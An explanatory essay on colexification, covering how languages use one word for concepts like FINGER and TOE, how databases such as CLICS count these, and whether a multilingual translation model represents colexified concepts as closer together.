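# Do neural networks confuse the same concepts that human languages put under one word?

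## What is colexification, and what counts as a network confusing two concepts?

Spanish has one word, *dedo*, for a finger and a toe, where English has two. Linguists say that Spanish *colexifies* the concepts FINGER and TOE, meaning that it expresses both with one word form. (Capitals mark a concept, which is a meaning apart from any language's word for it.) Brochhagen (2024) reports in *Language evolution in silico* that more than 130 languages with no connection to Spanish do the same, from Secoya in the Amazon to Takia in Papua New Guinea. Unconnected languages also often use one word for LEAF and FEATHER, or for HOLE and CAVE.

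Artificial neural networks also learn to tell meanings apart, and they confuse some pairs more than others. There is reason to expect these to be the same pairs that languages put under one word. Brochhagen points out that fingers and toes look alike and that people mention them in similar contexts. Since networks learn from images and text, a network might group the two without anyone teaching it to. If it did, that would lend some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners of the same world will arrive at largely the same high-level concepts. It would also give a rough guide to which other concepts, such as honesty and obedience, might be closer together inside a model than people assume.

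The resemblance is far from guaranteed, though. Brochhagen describes a 2018 experiment in which Bouchacourt and Baroni had two networks develop their own code for picking out images. One network received a picture and sent a message, which the other had to use to choose the right picture from several. The networks did almost as well on images distorted into something like coloured television static as on photographs of dogs and food. Their code apparently depended on shallow properties, such as the hue of certain pixels, and very little on what the pictures showed.

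### One form, several meanings

The linguist Alexandre François coined the term "colexification". *Semantic maps and the typology of colexification* (François 2008) defines two senses with different functions as colexified in a language if one word form can express either of them. The definition applies regardless of why the senses share a form, and the reasons vary.

German *böse* means both "angry" and "evil". These meanings are different (a mother who is *böse* with her child is usually just cross) but related, which makes the word an example of polysemy. Vietnamese *xanh* applies to both the sky and leaves, but it seems to have a single broad meaning that English divides into blue and green. Linguists call this vagueness. English *ear* is an example of homonymy, in which unrelated meanings share a form by accident. The ear on a head and the ear of grain come from two Old English words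 that came to sound alike.

Homonymy is usually easy to spot with a historical dictionary, but polysemy is much harder to distinguish from vagueness. Spanish *dedo*, for example, could have two meanings, "finger" and "toe", or the single meaning "digit". François treats two senses as distinct if another language has a word that covers one but not the other. English *straight* can mean "rectilinear", "honest" or "frank". The last two are arguably a single meaning for English speakers, but François lists them separately because French *droit* covers "rectilinear" and "honest" but not "frank". By the same test, FINGER and TOE are two concepts because English has a separate word for each, regardless of how Spanish speakers think of them.

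The inventory of concepts therefore depends on which languages linguists have studied. As far as François knows, no language has separate basic words for a male fish and a female fish, so they would not count as two concepts under his method. A network might well make distinctions that no language makes with separate words, and a comparison with colexification would miss them.

François also separates strict colexification, where exactly the same word has both meanings in the same period, from looser connections through compounds, derived words or shared history. For example, English connects "rectilinear" to "simple" only loosely, through *straightforward*. Later researchers use the term partial colexification when the words for two concepts share part of their form, as *grandfather* and *grandmother* do. Most language models split words into pieces, so a model may represent two words similarly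 just because they share a piece.

### Counting across languages

Linguists use word lists to find out how often a pairing recurs. A fieldworker takes a fixed questionnaire of concepts and writes down a language's word for each. The *Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications*, or CLICS, pools many such lists. Its builders match every item to an entry in a standard catalogue of concepts, so that "toe" in one list and "the toe" in another count as the same concept. They also match every language to a catalogue that gives its family, the group of languages with which it shares an ancestor. For each language, a program then records every pair of concepts that have the same word form.

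Rzymski, Tresoldi and colleagues (2020) published the third version of the database in *The Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, reproducible analysis of cross-linguistic polysemies*. The fourth version, whose data came out in 2025, covers 3,447 language varieties and 1,730 concepts. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) describe its website in *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application*.

Some questionnaires ask for a single word for "arm or hand", and older versions treated ARM OR HAND as a third concept, separate from ARM and HAND. Word lists from those questionnaires therefore added nothing to the colexification count for ARM and HAND, even though the question was worded as if one word covered both. The fourth version fixes this by splitting such entries in two.

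CLICS's *Concept TOE* page now lists 155 links between TOE and FINGER, up from 135 in the third version. FOOT is second with 15 links. SICK, SPOON and WANT are last with one each, and these look like cases where unrelated words happen to sound the same.

Raw totals like these can overstate the evidence. The third version of CLICS had 135 entries for FINGER and TOE, but it counted some languages twice, and 57 of the entries belong to just two families, Nakh-Daghestanian in the Caucasus and Atlantic-Congo in Africa. Makonde and Mwera both have *chala*, Jita has *echala* and Mbunga has *kyala*. These are surely one old word that related languages have kept, so the four entries are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting families instead of entries reduces the total from 135 to 29.

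The family count also helps weed out homonyms. An accident like *ear* is unlikely to happen again in an unrelated language. Colexifications that recur across several families are therefore the most likely to come from polysemy, as Johann-Mattis List (2023) notes in *Inference of partial colexifications from multilingual wordlists*. CLICS's *Colexifications for "FINGER" and "ONE"* page lists only two languages, one Australian and one African. The pairing may well be meaningful, since people count on their fingers, but two cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

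Borrowing also complicates the count, even when languages are grouped by family. The only Quechuan entry for FINGER and TOE is *didu* in Imbabura Quechua, which is plainly borrowed from Spanish *dedo*. The only Dravidian entry, Telugu *anguLi*, matches the Sanskrit *an̄guli-* elsewhere in the list.

A language can even borrow a colexification without borrowing the word, as François shows with HEAR and FEEL. Catalan and Italian merged the two meanings, which had separate verbs in Latin, while Mwotlap, a language of Vanuatu, inherited the colexification from its ancestor. Bislama, the creole of Vanuatu, uses *harem* for both. The form comes from English "hear him", but the range of meaning comes from the Oceanic languages around it, so comparing spellings would not reveal the loan. For FINGER and TOE, the remaining cases are spread across language families in Siberia, the Caucasus, East Africa,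 New Guinea and South America, so Brochhagen's view that neither common ancestry nor proximity explains the pattern seems right.

CLICS is less helpful for many other pairs. The third version covered fewer than 3,000 concepts, and the fourth covers fewer still, since its builders dropped concepts with too little data. Most are concrete, because fieldworkers' questionnaires mainly cover topics like body parts, kin, animals, weather and everyday actions.

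Coverage of each language is also patchy. The third version doesn't list Spanish or Catalan among the languages that use one word for FINGER and TOE, although both do. This can happen when a word list gives the Spanish for TOE as *dedo del pie* ("finger of the foot"), because a program that compares whole forms won't match it with *dedo*.

A missing link can therefore mean that a language has two words, or that nobody recorded one of them. Snee and List (2026), in *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection*, wrote a procedure to distinguish these cases and tried it on 20 languages and 20 concepts. For Rahung, a language variety of north-east India, the questionnaire left out seven of the 20 concepts, including PAIN and HUNGER, and an eighth was on the questionnaire but had no word beside it. They also report that only a few concepts in the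 database overlap reliably across languages. A pair may therefore have a low count because few languages use one word for both concepts, or because linguists seldom asked about both.

François suggests, very tentatively, that how often languages put two senses under one word might measure how close the senses are, though he calls the idea debatable. Comparing these frequencies with distances inside a network is one way to see whether an independent measure agrees.

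### Distances inside a network

A language model cuts text into words or pieces of words and assigns each piece a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the network's *representation* of that piece at that layer. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) studies a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. In that model, each list has 1,024 numbers, and the half that reads the source sentence has 12 layers. When a word is split into several pieces, Mathewson averages their lists.

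A list of numbers is also a vector: an arrow from the origin to a point in space. The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adds up the results. The bottom line is the length of u times the length of v, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

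Suppose an imaginary network uses only two numbers per word and represents *finger* as (4, 3), *toe* as (3, 4) and *river* as (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, the square root of 16 + 9. For *finger* and *toe*, the dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For *finger* and *river*, the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Doubling *finger* to (8, 6) would change neither cosine, because cosine depends only on the vectors' directions.

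Mathewson notes that the vectors in real networks tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which inflates every cosine. In the toy example, adding 10 to every number changes *finger* to (14, 13), *toe* to (13, 14) and *river* to (7, 14). The differences between the words are unchanged, but the cosine of *finger* and *river* rises from 0 to about 0.94, and that of *finger* and *toe* is above 0.99. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore informative only when compared with the cosines of unrelated words in the same network. To correct for the inflation, Mathewson subtracts the average of all the vectors and then removes the three directions along which they vary most.

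Moreover, the network represents words, whereas CLICS is about concepts. A researcher can get a vector for FINGER by averaging the vectors of the words for it in many languages, but this biases the comparison. *Dedo* means both FINGER and TOE, so a network given the word on its own returns the same vector for both concepts. Languages that colexify the pair therefore add nothing to the difference between the two averages. If 30 languages in a sample of 100 use one word, and the other 70 all show the same gap between their two words, the gap between the averages is 70% of that size. Averaging alone would then make pairs that more languages colexify come out closer, even if the network had learned nothing about the concepts.

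### Three kinds of confusion

"Confusing two concepts" could mean that their representations are close together, that they share features, or that a network responds to one as if it were the other. These often occur together, but none guarantees the others.

Two concepts can be close together and still be perfectly distinguishable. *Finger* at (4, 3) and *toe* at (3, 4) have a cosine of 0.96, yet a simple rule separates them, which is that the word is *finger* if the first number is larger. Each point lies about 0.7 from the line where the two numbers are equal, so random shifts smaller than that never cause an error. With 1,024 numbers, many more such rules are possible, and later layers can apply them. A high cosine shows that the network represents two concepts similarly overall, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the network can distinguish them.

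A *feature* is a direction in the representation space that stands for some property of the input. FINGER and TOE might share a feature for "digit", while FINGER also has one for "hand" and TOE has one for "foot". Suppose the three features are perpendicular. If all three are equally strong, the cosine between the vectors for FINGER and TOE is 0.5. If "hand" and "foot" are three times as strong as "digit", the cosine falls to 0.1, although the two concepts still share a feature. A network may also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions of different features then overlap, which can bring two concepts' vectors closer even if the concepts share no features.

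An error is evidence of conceptual confusion only when the input made clear which concept was meant. Someone who has stubbed a toe might type *me duele el dedo*, "my *dedo* hurts", and a translation model might wrongly translate it as "my finger hurts". But *dedo* can mean either finger or toe, and a human translator would do no better without more context. The model might still separate English *finger* and *toe* flawlessly. A network can also mix up two concepts that it represents quite differently at one layer, if later layers don't use the difference.

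### What it would take to track the human pattern

One pair of concepts that sit close together in a network is little evidence that the network *tracks* colexification. To track it, the network should confuse two concepts more when more language families use one word for both. A pair colexified in 29 families should generally be closer together or more often confused than a pair colexified in five. This relation must also hold after accounting for more mundane explanations.

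Shared spelling is the easiest to deal with. A researcher can leave out every language in which the two words are identical, along with words that share an origin or a part. Mathewson excludes identical forms and words of common origin, and also makes comparisons within a single category of meaning and within a single part of speech.

Those last comparisons address a bigger problem, ordinary relatedness. Fingers and toes are both body parts. Their words also have high *distributional similarity*, meaning that they occur in similar contexts, and language models learn largely from context. Finding FINGER closer to TOE than to RAIN would show only that the network distinguishes body parts from weather. A fairer comparison is with pairs that are about as related but that languages rarely put under one word. In the third version of CLICS, the *Concept FINGER* page lists 20 links to HAND and none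 to ELBOW. WEDNESDAY and THURSDAY are an even harder case because they are so similar. According to Brochhagen, languages give them separate words because listeners would otherwise mix them up. If a network's distances reflected relatedness alone, such pairs would be at least as close as FINGER and TOE.

The influence of the training languages is the hardest to rule out. In Spanish text, *dedo* appears near both rings and socks. A model that learns to match Spanish with English could represent *finger* and *toe* similarly because Spanish uses one word for both, in which case it would have copied the human pairing rather than arrived at it independently. Leaving Spanish out of the measurement does not help, because the influence came in during training. Better evidence would come from a network trained only on English or only on images, or from pairs that share a word only in languages the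 network never saw. FINGER and TOE are a poor choice for that last test because Russian, Polish, Bengali and Modern Hebrew also use one word for both, and a large multilingual model will have read plenty of text in each.

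## Which meanings do languages put under one word, and why?

Many languages use one word for FIRE and FLAME, while only a few use one for FIRE and FEVER. To explain such differences, Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Conceptual relations predict colexification across languages* that two meanings are more likely to share a word when people find them easy to connect. Speakers often use an existing word when they need to talk about something new. The new meaning is easier for listeners to guess and for children to learn if it is close to the old one.

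Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 246 languages from 41 families, using the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a collection of word lists covering 1,310 meanings. They averaged within each family before combining the figures, then checked the results with only one language per family. Their supplement lists the 100 pairs of meanings that most often share a word. With the figures averaged by family, MOON and MONTH come first, followed by FLESH and MEAT, then TREE and WOOD. FINGERNAIL and CLAW are also in the top ten, but FINGER and TOE are not on the list.

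### Association and similarity

Xu and colleagues compared five possible predictors of colexification. The first was association, which they measured mainly with data from Human Brain Cloud, an online game in which players see a word and type the first word that comes to mind. The game has collected about four million responses.

The second was similarity of context. Xu and colleagues measured it as the cosine between two words' vectors from word2vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word from the words that tend to occur around it.

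The other three predictors are how common the two words are in English books, how much the concepts differ in concreteness, and how much they differ in pleasantness. None of these directly measures a relation between meanings, but the differences in concreteness and pleasantness serve as rough signs of metaphor. For example, English *slime* began as a word for a substance and later came to mean moral evil as well.

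Xu and colleagues first tested how well each measure could distinguish pairs that at least two languages colexify from pairs that at most one does. They used 8,909 pairs of the first kind and drew an equal number of the second kind at random, so guessing would be right half the time. Association classified about 70% of the pairs correctly, and nearly all its errors were colexified pairs that players had not linked. Similarity alone did about as well as all five measures together. Word frequency did no better than guessing. The two signs of metaphor did better than guessing but added almost nothing to a model that already included association and similarity.

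It is harder to predict how often languages colexify a pair. Association was the best predictor and similarity the second best, but both correlations were weak. The charts showing them go up to only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Indirect links, such as the one between BIRCH and SAP through TREE, also mattered. Pairs that players linked directly shared a word most often, followed by pairs that needed one concept in between, then pairs that needed two.

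The similarity result is a modest direct test of whether networks group the meanings that languages colexify. Word2vec learned these vectors from English text, and Xu and colleagues removed English from the colexification data, so the vectors helped to predict pairings in languages the network was not trained on.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. English spelling still affects the vectors. LIGHT in colour and LIGHT in weight are among the most similar pairs on the list because they are spelled the same in English. Most of the randomly drawn pairs were also probably as unrelated as FIRE and GRANDFATHER, which makes the test easy.

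The lists in the supplement also show that strongly related meanings often don't share a word. Players had directly linked 92 of the 100 pairs that languages colexify most, but only 47 of the 100 pairs that players linked most strongly share a word in even one of the languages. The five strongest links are HUSBAND and WIFE, BUY and SELL, EAST and WEST, SALT and PEPPER, and DOG and CAT. Similarly, only 46 of word2vec's 100 closest pairs share a word in any of the languages, partly because so many of them are pairs of numbers, such as THREE and SIX.

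### The cost of sharing a word

Xu and colleagues suspected that some related meanings have separate words because people need to distinguish them. They thought it unlikely that any language would use the same word for MOTHER and FATHER, because context would often not show which parent the speaker meant.

Linguists describe this as a trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. The simplest language would have one word for everything, which would make it very easy to learn but useless for communication. The most informative language would have a separate word for every meaning, and nobody could remember them all. Real languages fall at different points in between. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) gives the example of Turkish, which has *sen* for addressing one person and *siz* for a group. English uses *you* for both,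 so listeners have to work out which the speaker means.

How often a shared word causes misunderstanding depends on the context. Suppose a word has two meanings, and the context always makes one of them 95% likely. A listener who picks the likelier meaning will be wrong one time in 20. If the context leaves the two equally likely, the listener will be wrong half the time. Sharing means one less word to learn in both cases, so it is worthwhile in the first but not in the second. *Contextual confusability* is how hard it is to tell from the context which of two meanings a speaker intends. It is high for LEFT and RIGHT, since someone giving directions could easily mean either. It is lower for FINGER and TOE, because a mention of a ring or a sock usually shows which one the speaker means.

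Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual similarity and communicative need shape colexification*, had people face this trade-off in a two-player game of 135 rounds. In each round, both players saw the same two English nouns, such as MOTOR and ESSAY. One player sent a made-up word, such as *fuwo* or *qohe*, to indicate one of the nouns, and the other guessed which noun it was. Both then learned whether the guess was right, and they swapped roles. Each game had ten meanings but only seven words, so some words had to cover more than one meaning. Six of the meanings formed three pairs of near-synonyms, such as DRIZZLE and RAIN, and the other four were unrelated to any other meaning in the game.

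In the baseline version, every pair of meanings came up three times. In the other version, each pair of near-synonyms came up 11 times and most other pairs only twice. Each meaning appeared 27 times in both versions, so the versions differed only in which meanings the players most often had to tell apart.

Karjus and colleagues looked at cases where a player had to communicate a meaning that had a near-synonym, and chose a word that player had last used for a different meaning. They estimated the probability that the two meanings were near-synonyms of each other, as when a player used *fuwo* for both DRIZZLE and RAIN. Among 41 pairs of students, this probability by the end of the game was 0.69 in the baseline version and 0.29 in the version where the near-synonyms kept coming up together. A repeat with 53 pairs of players recruited online gave 0.72 and 0.46.

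Players evidently preferred to give similar meanings the same word, but less so when this made communication harder. One pair of players, for example, used one word for RAIN and STYLE and another for DRIZZLE and ORGAN, which kept the two kinds of rain apart. The preference did not disappear, though. If players had reused words at random, a meaning would have shared its word with its near-synonym about one time in nine (0.11), since there were nine other meanings in the game. The observed rates of 0.29 and 0.46 are both well above that.

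A third experiment added near-synonyms that players seldom had to distinguish, which made the problem easier to avoid. Karjus and colleagues expected players to let those share words and save the remaining words for the pairs they needed to tell apart, but the results barely changed.

In a fourth experiment, players had ten words for the ten meanings. The two versions of the game gave similar results, and players tended to use different words for near-synonyms in both. This suggests that people merge similar meanings mainly when words are scarce. No real language has a fixed limit of seven words, though memory sets a looser limit. All the players also already knew English, which has a separate word for each of these meanings.

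### Neither too distant nor too close

Brochhagen and Boleda (2022), in *When do languages use the same word for different meanings?*, looked for the same balance in real languages. They predicted a "Goldilocks" curve, in which colexification becomes more likely as two meanings become more related, then less likely as they become too easy to confuse.

They started with the third version of CLICS and took every usable case of a language having one word for two concepts. They then added an equal number of randomly chosen cases where a language had separate words. This gave them 203,056 data points, covering 1,453 meanings and 1,259 languages. Each data point records whether one particular language uses the same word for one particular pair. Their model has this form:

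logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ · resource + s(relatedness) + β₂ · P + β₃ · G

Here p is the probability that the language uses one word for the pair. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 when p is one half and can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The β terms are weights fitted to the data.

P accounts for common ancestry, and G for contact between neighbours. Each is a tally of the other languages that colexify the same pair, with nearer languages counting for more. A language at distance 0.1 adds 0.9, and one at distance 0.8 adds 0.2. For P, the distance comes from comparing the languages' word lists, and for G it is distance on the globe.

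The term s(relatedness) tests the hypothesis. It is a smooth curve whose shape depends on the data, so it can rise, fall or level off. The fitting procedure penalises bends, so a hump will appear only if it substantially improves the predictions.

Brochhagen and Boleda measured relatedness using Dutch and English words, because no other language had good enough resources. The *resource* term records which of the two languages a score came from. They tried three measures. The first was the similarity of the words' vectors in fastText, which, like word2vec, learns from text. The second was how strongly people associate the words, based on experiments where people respond to a cue word. In English, the pair *toe* and *finger* scores 0.47 for vector similarity and 0.41 for association, while *toe* and *bird* scores 0.06 and 0.02. The third measure combined the other two into one score.

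The combined score predicted colexification best, although its lead over association alone was only about twice the margin of statistical error. The text vectors were clearly the worst of the three. Association also beat text vectors when Xu and colleagues predicted how often languages colexify a pair. People's associations therefore seem to contain information about colexification that these simple text-trained models lack.

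With the combined score, the model was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Relatedness accounts for only part of this accuracy. The P and G terms include information about how many other languages colexify the pair, which is a strong clue. The randomly chosen pairs were also mostly easy, as in the study by Xu and colleagues.

The curve rises as predicted. The model gives THREE and YES a very low probability of sharing a word, and BRIGHT and YELLOW a higher one. The rise stops among the most closely related pairs. TUESDAY and THURSDAY are more related than CALF and CATTLE, but the model gives them a lower probability of sharing a word. The far end of the curve is uncertain because few pairs are that closely related. The best estimate is that colexification becomes less likely there, but the data are also compatible with it levelling off. Brochhagen and Boleda acknowledge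 that if it only levels off, the pressure to avoid confusion is weaker than they expected.

In a second analysis, Brochhagen and Boleda looked at confusability more directly. There is no agreed way to list all the meanings that are plausible alternatives to each other in conversation, so they used opposites, which are recorded in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. Across 2,279 languages, they compared 79 pairs of opposites with 70 part-whole pairs, such as TOE and FOOT, and 155 pairs where one thing is a kind of the other, such as CALF and CATTLE.

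Opposites shared a word less often than either of the other two types, which had about equal rates, even though opposites had the most similar text vectors of the three. But opposites still shared a word more often than the million or so pairs with none of these relations. Brochhagen and Boleda argue that being related makes opposites more likely to share a word, while the need to tell them apart makes it less likely.

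Some opposites do often share a word. At least 40 languages use one word for LEND and BORROW, including Komi in northern Russia, Guaraní in South America and Takia in Papua New Guinea. German *leihen* can have either meaning without much confusion because the pronoun makes the direction clear. *Ich leihe dir* means "I lend you" and *ich leihe mir* means "I borrow".

Kinship terms are another exception. GRANDSON/GRANDDAUGHTER ranks sixth in the family-weighted list that Xu and colleagues compiled, and NEPHEW/NIECE and BROTHER/SISTER are both in the top 100. The two meanings in each pair differ only in sex, much as opposites differ in a single respect. Perhaps speakers can often do without the distinction, as English speakers do with *cousin*.

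Brochhagen and Boleda also suggest that the need to avoid confusion helps explain why metaphor is so common. English *go* covers both children going to the library and voters going from a liberal position to a conservative one. The two uses belong to such different subjects that listeners rarely mix them up. This is still a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues found that a gap in concreteness added almost nothing to their predictions, but this is at most weak evidence against it, because their crude measure gives a high score to any pairing of a concrete concept with an abstract one, whether or not a metaphor connects them.

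Opposites, like weekdays, are a hard case for the comparison with neural networks because they are closely related but languages tend to keep them apart. A network's internal vectors don't have to be clear to a listener, so there is no obvious reason for a network to separate opposites too. Opposites are a better test of whether networks do so than meanings at the top of the Goldilocks curve, where the human data are uncertain.

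### Sharing part of a word

Two concepts can share part of a word rather than a whole one. In Mandarin, for example, "mouth" is *zuǐ* and "lips" is *zuǐchún*. Brochhagen and three colleagues included this pattern, called partial colexification, in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to UPF's press release, *Why do both birds and planes have wings?*, they analysed 1,995 languages from 193 families, with 25,138 cases of full colexification and 193,587 of partial colexification.

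For each pair of meanings, the researchers asked whether a language uses the same form, forms that share a part, or completely different forms. *Reuse what you can, differentiate what you must*, a post by one of them, explains that the effect of similarity between the meanings depends on how easily people could confuse them in context.

BREAST and SUCK are closely related but rarely need to be told apart in the same context, so languages are more likely to use one word for both. One is a thing and the other an action, and grammar usually shows which is meant. HEAR and LISTEN are also closely related, but they occur in the same contexts, so languages are more likely to give them words that share a part. German, for instance, has *hören* for "hear" and *zuhören* for "listen". The same goes for ANKLE and WRIST, which in German are *Fußgelenk* and *Handgelenk*, literally "foot joint" and "hand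 joint". BEARD and TWO are neither similar nor likely to occur in the same context, and their words usually have nothing in common.

The post gives the direction of these tendencies but not their size. HEAR and LISTEN illustrate how loose the tendencies can be. In the family-weighted list from Xu and colleagues, they are the 13th most common pair to share a whole word.

Sharing a part is a compromise that lets learners reuse something they already know while listeners still hear a difference. Similarly, *twenty-one* and *twenty-two* are exact, but a speaker only has to remember a few basic words and the rule for combining them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes work by Denić and Szymanik, who analysed number systems as a balance between how many basic words a language needs and how complex its numerals are on average. With fewer basic words, the numerals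 become longer or more complicated.

Partial colexification is harder to measure than full colexification, because two words can easily share a few sounds by chance. Brochhagen and colleagues counted a pattern only if it occurred in at least a few language families, and their findings held up when they made the threshold stricter or looser. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) reports that manual checks have found automatic detection highly accurate for patterns that recur across several families.

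Partial patterns also vary more between language families than whole-word patterns do. The post suggests this is because partial patterns combine several ways of building words, such as compounds and prefixes, which some languages use far more than others.

This complicates any comparison with a network. CLICS-style counts of full colexification treat *hören* and *zuhören* as different words, just as they treat the words for BEARD and TWO. A network that represents HEAR and LISTEN similarly might then seem to depart from the human pattern, even though German also links them by a shared word part. A fairer comparison would treat partial sharing as a separate outcome.

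### What varies with culture and ancestry

The need to tell two things apart varies from place to place. A 2016 study by Regier and others, cited by Karjus and colleagues, found that languages in warmer climates are more likely to use one word for ICE and SNOW. People in cold climates have more reason to distinguish them. Emotion words also differ between cultures.

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) trained models on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and compared how each language's words relate to one another. The languages were more alike in how they organise meanings within a subject area than in how they relate one area to another. The study measured similarity between words, not colexification, but it suggests that comparisons within a single area, such as body parts, may be more dependable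 than comparisons across areas.

Related languages can also differ. German uses *Mann* for both HUSBAND and MAN, while English has two words, so something must have changed since they split from their common ancestor. Gfeller, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns*, used such differences to estimate how easily colexifications come and go. They placed 156 languages on the family trees of Austronesian, Indo-European and Uralic. They then modelled each pair of concepts as switching between two states, sharing a word and not sharing one, at these rates:

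rate of gaining a shared word = s × p

rate of losing a shared word = s × (1 − p)

Here s is the speed of change and p is the share of languages that would use one word in the long run. If p is 0.8, a language with two words gains a shared word at a rate of 0.8s, and a language with one word loses it at a rate of 0.2s. Doubling s doubles both rates but leaves the long-run share at 80%. Because s and p are separate, we can use the model to distinguish a colexification that is common because it keeps reappearing from one that is common because it seldom disappears.

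In Austronesian and Uralic, a pair of meanings that scored one unit higher on the association scale changed about a quarter as fast, although the Uralic estimate is very imprecise. Closely associated pairs also appeared to change more slowly in Indo-European, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. These speeds are relative, so they show which colexifications tend to outlast others but not how many centuries any of them last.

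Association also made a shared word more likely in the long run in Austronesian and Indo-European, but this effect was not clear in Uralic. Colexifications of frequently used concepts changed faster in Austronesian and Indo-European. In Indo-European, pairs of concepts that often have borrowed words were less likely to be colexified in the long run. None of these effects was clear in all three families.

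The mismatch has several possible explanations. Each family had its own set of concept pairs, and the Uralic set was by far the smallest. Gfeller and colleagues included only pairs that at least five languages in a family colexify, so they had few weakly associated pairs for comparison. The association scores came from speakers of English, Dutch and Spanish, who may not associate the same concepts as speakers of Austronesian languages. The model also didn't account for contact between languages. Gfeller and colleagues cite earlier research on Europe which found that colexifications change faster than word forms and spread more readily between unrelated languages.

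Gfeller and colleagues tentatively suggest that some colexifications last because speakers regard the two meanings as the same thing and so have little reason to adopt separate words. Knives may be an example. Of the 328 language varieties in CLICS with a word for a knife used for eating, 282 use the same word for knives in general. German *scharf* means both "sharp" and "spicy", which speakers are much more likely to see as two meanings, so a new word could more easily take over one of them. If this is right, some of the most durable colexifications are cases of vagueness. A network that hardly distinguished the two kinds of knife would then be weaker evidence of a shared pattern than one that grouped SHARP with SPICY, because it would be matching a single broad concept.

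## Are colexified meanings closer together inside a translation model?

Mathewson compared the distances between concepts inside the translation model NLLB-200 with the colexifications in the CLICS database. Concepts that share a word in several language families were usually closer together in the network than concepts that never share one, but the difference was modest. The study first appeared in March 2026, and Mathewson rewrote much of it in November, adding more pairs of concepts and more controls.

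The 101 concepts come from the Swadesh list, which the linguist Morris Swadesh drew up in the 1950s as a sample of meanings that almost every language has a word for. They include body parts, animals, natural phenomena, everyday actions and pronouns. Fieldworkers nearly always ask about these concepts, so gaps in CLICS should affect their 5,050 pairs less than pairs of other concepts.

CLICS has fewer than 100 concepts for many languages with little digital text, according to *Crosslingual Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Languages Based on Multilingual Colexification Graphs* (2023). That study extracted colexifications from translations of the same text and found many correct ones that CLICS lacks. A few of the pairs that Mathewson treats as never colexified may therefore share a word in some language, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

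### From words to concepts

NLLB-200 takes in words, so Mathewson needed a way to get from 135 languages' words for a concept to the concept itself. The study feeds in each word in two ways. One puts it into an English sentence, "I saw a ___ near the river", so that the German for DOG gives "I saw a Hund near the river". The other gives the network the word alone. (The March version describes the sentence as translated into each language, but the November version explains that it stayed in English.)

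The sentence only suits nouns, but the list also contains verbs and pronouns, so the network had to process inputs like "I saw a we near the river". The shared English words also make the vectors from different languages more alike. A bare word avoids both problems but gives no context to show which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended.

Mathewson found that each word's vector is roughly a sum of a few parts:

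vector = overall average + concept part + language part + remainder

The concept part is the average of a concept's words across all the languages, minus the overall average. The language part is the average of a language's words, minus the overall average. The remainder is whatever is left.

Suppose the first of the 1,024 numbers in each vector is 7 for English *fire*, 3 for English *water*, 5 for Swahili *moto* ("fire") and 3 for Swahili *maji* ("water"). The overall average is 4.5. The two words for fire average 6, so the concept part of FIRE is +1.5. The two English words average 5, so the language part of English is +0.5. Adding both parts to the overall average gives 4.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6.5 for English *fire*. The actual number is 7, so the remainder is 0.5.

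The language part accounts for 25.7% of the variation among the vectors with bare words, but only 3.8% in the English sentence, because so much of the input is the same for every language.

To measure how well the network groups translations, Mathewson divided the average distance between words for different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. For bare words, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 for shuffled data. Subtracting the language part raised it to 2.46. For words in the English sentence, the same subtraction raised the ratio from 2.25 to 2.69. With the language part removed, translations of a concept are on average less than half as far apart as words for different concepts, so the average across languages is a reasonable stand-in for the concept.

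The average over 135 languages is an imperfect summary because it leaves out the remainder, which makes up about 30% of the variation and is partly meaningful. Mathewson compared the remainders of paired words within each language, using 15 related pairs, such as EAT and DRINK, and seven unrelated pairs, such as STONE and SLEEP. The average cosine was 0.17 for the related pairs and about 0 for the unrelated ones, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. If a language's word for EAT is slightly away from its usual position, its word for DRINK tends to be shifted in the same direction.

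### The colexification result

Mathewson counted a pair of concepts as colexified if they share a word in at least three language families, which screens out most accidental homonyms. Some pairs in CLICS are far above that threshold. According to the study's companion website, *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, FOOT and LEG share a word in 52 families, and HAND and ARM share one in 48.

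The 201 pairs that met the threshold had an average cosine similarity of 0.37. The 3,258 pairs with no recorded colexification averaged 0.29, and pairs that share a word in only one language family averaged barely more, at 0.30. This small difference makes sense if many of the one-family cases are accidents, like English *ear*.

Mathewson also ranked all 5,050 pairs by the number of families that colexify them and compared this with their ranking by similarity. The correlation was only 0.13, partly because only 4% of the pairs are colexified in three or more families. Most of the others are close to the same average, so their order is largely noise.

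When Mathewson compared only pairs within the same category of meaning, such as two natural phenomena or two actions, the correlation rose to 0.32. This is perhaps the most encouraging result in the study, because the correlation should have disappeared within categories if the network had only grouped body parts with body parts and animals with animals.

Neither correlation shows that the network closely follows the number of families. Most pairs have a count of zero, so either correlation could come mainly from the difference between widely colexified pairs and the rest. The correlation among the 201 colexified pairs alone would be more informative.

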